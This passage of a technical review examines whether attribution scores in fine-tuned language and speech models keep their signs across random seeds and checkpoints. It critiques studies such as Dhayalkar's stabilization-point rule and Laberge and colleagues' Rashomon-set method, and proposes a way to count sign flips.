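Even with signed scores, correlation would be a poor test of whether signs agree, because it can stay at 1 when some scores change sign. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, recommend adding a box plot of each word's scores across all the seeds. With signed scores, these plots would show whether the models agree on a word's sign.

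Averaging a word's score over seeds can hide disagreement about its sign. If a word scores +0.5 in 60 models and −0.5 in 40, its average of +0.1 looks like weak support, although no model gives it a weak score. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert raise the possibility that explanations fall into a few distinct groups, but they leave the question open.

Bogaert and Standaert, in *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, tried to reduce how much explanations vary between seeds. Training only the classification head of CamemBERT made the explanations much more stable, with the same average accuracy of 96%. Storing the weights of the fully fine-tuned models with only 4 bits each did not make them more stable, although it also greatly reduced the amount of information that fine-tuning could change.

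They warn that freezing hides the problem more than it solves it. All the frozen models share weights from a single pre-training run, which involved its own random choices. A different pre-trained model might lead to different explanations, and few people can afford to repeat pre-training to check.

### Signed scores from speech models

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues did use signed scores in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. They fine-tuned the speech transformer wav2vec2 with nine seeds to identify a speaker, the speaker's gender or the intent of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task. They then measured how much the top 20% of scores overlapped between each pair of seeds. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 20%.

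For most tasks, even integrated gradients (IG), generally the most consistent method, didn't reach 50% agreement when scoring short stretches of sound. LIME was barely above chance. Removing whole words instead of 10-millisecond slices gave much higher agreement for spoken commands, which depend on particular words, but not consistently for identifying speakers or their gender.

LIME's result is ambiguous because its random sampling also affects the scores. Three seconds of sound contain 300 slices, and a limited number of altered copies can give noisy scores for that many features. Without repeated runs of LIME on the same model, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the seeds. IG and removal don't sample, so when either method's scores differ between models, the difference comes from the models.

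A reversed sign would usually lower the overlap, because a slice that went from strongly positive to strongly negative would drop from the top of the list to the bottom. But a slice that fell from +0.9 to +0.1 might also drop out of the top 20%, and the overlap would be the same in both cases.

### Changes of rank in DistilBERT

The closest work to a count of sign flips in a text transformer measures changes in token rank instead. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews with five random seeds, ranked the tokens of test sentences by how much attention they received, and checked whether neighbouring tokens swapped ranks between models. By the 10% criterion, 14.5% of neighbouring pairs were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad". The figure was the same after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and after three.

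If just one of the five models orders a pair differently, that pair exceeds the 10% threshold. The models' full rankings were also highly correlated, at about 0.96. Attention weights are never negative, so a change in their ranking doesn't show whether signs would change.

Caraker and colleagues report a far higher figure, 88%, for ten copies of DistilBERT with random noise added to the attention weights. They treat these copies as representing the full range of models that training could have produced. But they made the copies from the general pre-trained model, which has no trained classifier, so nothing guarantees that the copies would be equally good at any task. The figure from fine-tuning is more relevant to anyone who retrains a classifier.

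### Checkpoints of one training run

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) studied when explanations stop changing during fine-tuning. The experiments used two small transformers, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on film reviews and on judging whether a sentence answers a question. After each of five epochs, Dhayalkar computed gradient-times-input scores for the correct label on the same 500 texts. The "drift" at an epoch is 1 minus the rank correlation between that epoch's scores and the previous epoch's, averaged over the texts.

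Dhayalkar ranks the scores by absolute value, so a word that goes from +0.4 to −0.4 counts as unchanged. Keeping the signs would not be enough, because gradient times input may be the wrong method. In the masking test on RoBERTa, its signed scores did worse than random ones on film reviews.

The stabilization point is the earliest epoch at which the average drift over that epoch and the next is no higher than a threshold. The threshold is the median drift of the run. Five epochs give four drifts, $D_2$ to $D_5$, so the rule is

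$$\text{RSP} = \min\Big\{t : \tfrac{1}{2}(D_t + D_{t+1}) \le \tau\Big\}, \qquad \tau = \mathrm{median}(D_2, D_3, D_4, D_5)$$

The result was epoch 3 in all 24 runs. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that explanations settle early, but the rule gives the same answer whenever drift falls steadily. In that case the two middle values are $D_3$ and $D_4$, so the threshold is $(D_3 + D_4)/2$. Epoch 2 fails because $(D_2 + D_3)/2$ is larger than this. Epoch 3 passes because its average is exactly the threshold. Two invented runs illustrate the point:

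| Drift at epochs 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Threshold | Average for epoch 2 | Average for epoch 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 | 0.585 | 0.595 | 0.585 | 3 |

In the second run, the explanations are still changing almost as much at the end as at the start. The rule also gives 3 when the drift doesn't fall steadily, if $D_2$ is larger than any two of the later drifts combined. With ten epochs of steadily falling drift, the rule would always give 6, so the result depends on the length of training. A fixed threshold, such as the drift between two seeds at the same epoch, would avoid this dependence.

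Dhayalkar's other experiment adds a shortcut to the training data, an artificial token that gives away the label and appears at the start of a text with 80% probability. The token's share of the total absolute attribution peaked around epoch 3, while accuracy on normal texts stayed high. This shows that the models responded to the token, but not that its score had the expected sign.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* does keep the signs. It follows Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model, through about 12 checkpoints of its later training, using instructions that the model failed to follow at an early checkpoint. As in the comma example, a negative score favours the right answer. The paper adds up the AttnLRP scores over three parts of the text: the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far.

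The sums for the instruction, the request and the answer so far all became more negative as training went on. The largest drop came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. This drop was mostly in the sums for the request and the answer so far, while the sum for the instruction fell more gradually. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered all three further, and the final stage of reinforcement learning changed them less.

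The paper treats these shifts as evidence that training corrects errors in an interpretable way. Some of the change would have appeared anyway, because the logit difference fell and LRP scores roughly add up to it. Some improvement was also likely because the cases are all failures of one early checkpoint. A later checkpoint that was no better overall would probably get some of them right by chance. The sums also combine many tokens, so a total can fall without any sign changing, or stay the same while several signs reverse.

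### How to count sign flips

None of these studies counts how often a token's sign changes from one seed or checkpoint to the next. Such a count needs little more than many equally accurate models and a set of texts that all the models classify the same way, both of which Bogaert and colleagues already had.

The target should be the difference between two logits, because the part common to all the logits depends partly on the seed. All models must also use the same baseline text, but their outputs on it can still vary with the seed, as in the example with "fine". Recording each model's output on that text would show how many of the sign flips come from the baseline.

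Flips matter more for large scores than for small ones. Suppose a token's score follows a bell curve across seeds. Two randomly chosen models give it opposite signs 43% of the time if its average is half a standard deviation above zero, but only about 4% of the time if its average is two standard deviations above zero. A single flip rate for all tokens would mix these cases, and a long text with many unimportant words could make a method look unreliable. Reporting separate rates for tokens with small, medium and large scores would be better. Researchers could use half of the models to group the tokens by score size and the other half to count flips, so that a score that is large only by chance doesn't end up in the wrong group.

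For a method that samples, one also has to subtract the explainer's own noise. Let *q* be the probability that a run of the method on a given model gives the token a plus, and $\bar q$ the average of *q* over models. Two runs on different models disagree with probability $2\bar q(1-\bar q)$, and two runs on the same model disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Averaged over models, the difference is

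$$2\bar q(1-\bar q) - \overline{2q(1-q)} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

which is zero if every model has the same chance of producing a plus. Suppose a token gets a plus in 90% of runs on half of the models and in 70% of runs on the other half. Explanations from different models then disagree 32% of the time, which looks like serious instability. But explanations of the same model disagree 30% of the time, so retraining accounts for only 2 percentage points.

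Removal needs no such correction. For a text of 50 tokens and 100 models, it requires 5,100 classifier runs, which is little compute for a model of BERT's size. Repeating the count across checkpoints would show whether signs become stable during training, provided several seeds are available for comparison.

### Reporting only the signs that good models share

As a remedy, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose in *Partial Order in Chaos* to report a feature's sign only if it is the same in every model of a given type whose error is below a chosen limit. These models are known as the Rashomon set. If they disagree on a feature's sign, the researchers leave that feature out. They apply the same rule to claims that one feature matters more than another.

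For linear regression, one can check this without training any extra models. Suppose the features all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best model gives a feature the weight $\hat w$, and the limit allows the mean squared error to rise by δ. If the feature has a correlation of *c* with one other feature and none with the rest, its weight in the acceptable models ranges over

$$\hat w \pm \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-c^2}}$$

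With a weight of −0.15 and a δ of 0.01, an uncorrelated feature has weights between −0.25 and −0.05, so all the models agree on its sign. With a correlation of 0.9, the range widens to between −0.38 and +0.08, so the models can disagree on the sign. This happens because when two features carry nearly the same information, models can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on performance. Laberge and colleagues removed strongly correlated features from their housing data because they expected them to increase disagreement.

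The housing model predicts sale prices from 15 features. For the cheapest house, which has no garage, the best model gives the missing garage a negative score. Some models whose error is at most $200 higher give it a positive score, so the method doesn't report the sign. For one of the most expensive houses, all the models give its very large garage a positive score.

Another example uses models trained to imitate the COMPAS risk scores. Laberge and colleagues compare a 22-year-old Black man who received a risk score of 6 with a 54-year-old white man who received a 3, although the older man had more prior offences and a more serious charge. With the older man as the baseline, IG gives race a positive score for the best model and a negative score for other models whose loss is at most 2% higher. For all of them, age has a positive score, the largest of any feature. These data therefore don't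 settle whether race raised the younger man's risk score. The disagreement also doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, since the imitations use 7 features and COMPAS uses 137.

In a third test, which predicted incomes, the method compared all random forests that could be made from at least 798 of 1,000 decision trees. It kept 54% of the possible statements about signs and relative importance. For one person near the decision boundary, being self-employed had a negative score on average but a positive score in some forests, so the method left that feature out.

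### One dissenting model

If a rule requires all models to agree, one exception among 1,000 is enough to block a conclusion. Laberge and colleagues defend this rule on two grounds. A majority rule could produce contradictory rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A. And if the one model that disagrees really is as good as the others, its existence is reason enough for doubt. The ranking argument doesn't apply to signs, which can't form such a cycle. For signs alone, one could report the share of models that agree and let readers decide whether 99.9% is enough.

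The share would also be easier to interpret than unanimous agreement when only a sample of models is available, because unanimity depends heavily on how many models are sampled. If 5% of all good models give a word a minus, five random models will all agree on its sign 77% of the time, 20 models 36% of the time and 100 models less than 1% of the time.

The more serious objection is that Laberge and colleagues can search the whole set of good models only for certain simple types of model. They concede that for neural networks the set may be too large to estimate, and that training and explaining many models may take more effort than it is worth. For large networks, they suggest training a few models that are as different from one another as possible, but they leave this to future work. Their paper includes a small example of what this might look like, in which five neural networks agreed on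 the signs of three features that affected the outcome and disagreed on the sign of a fourth that had no effect.

Computing time is less of an obstacle for text classifiers of BERT's size. Bogaert and colleagues needed about four minutes per epoch on one graphics card, so training 200 models for two epochs each takes about 27 hours. Explaining 1,000 articles with 100 of those models takes another seven hours. For a language model with many billions of parameters, most users cannot do even a handful of full training runs. Fine-tuning one pre-trained model with several seeds is practical in both cases, but it covers only part of the set of good models, because every copy starts from the same pre-trained weights.
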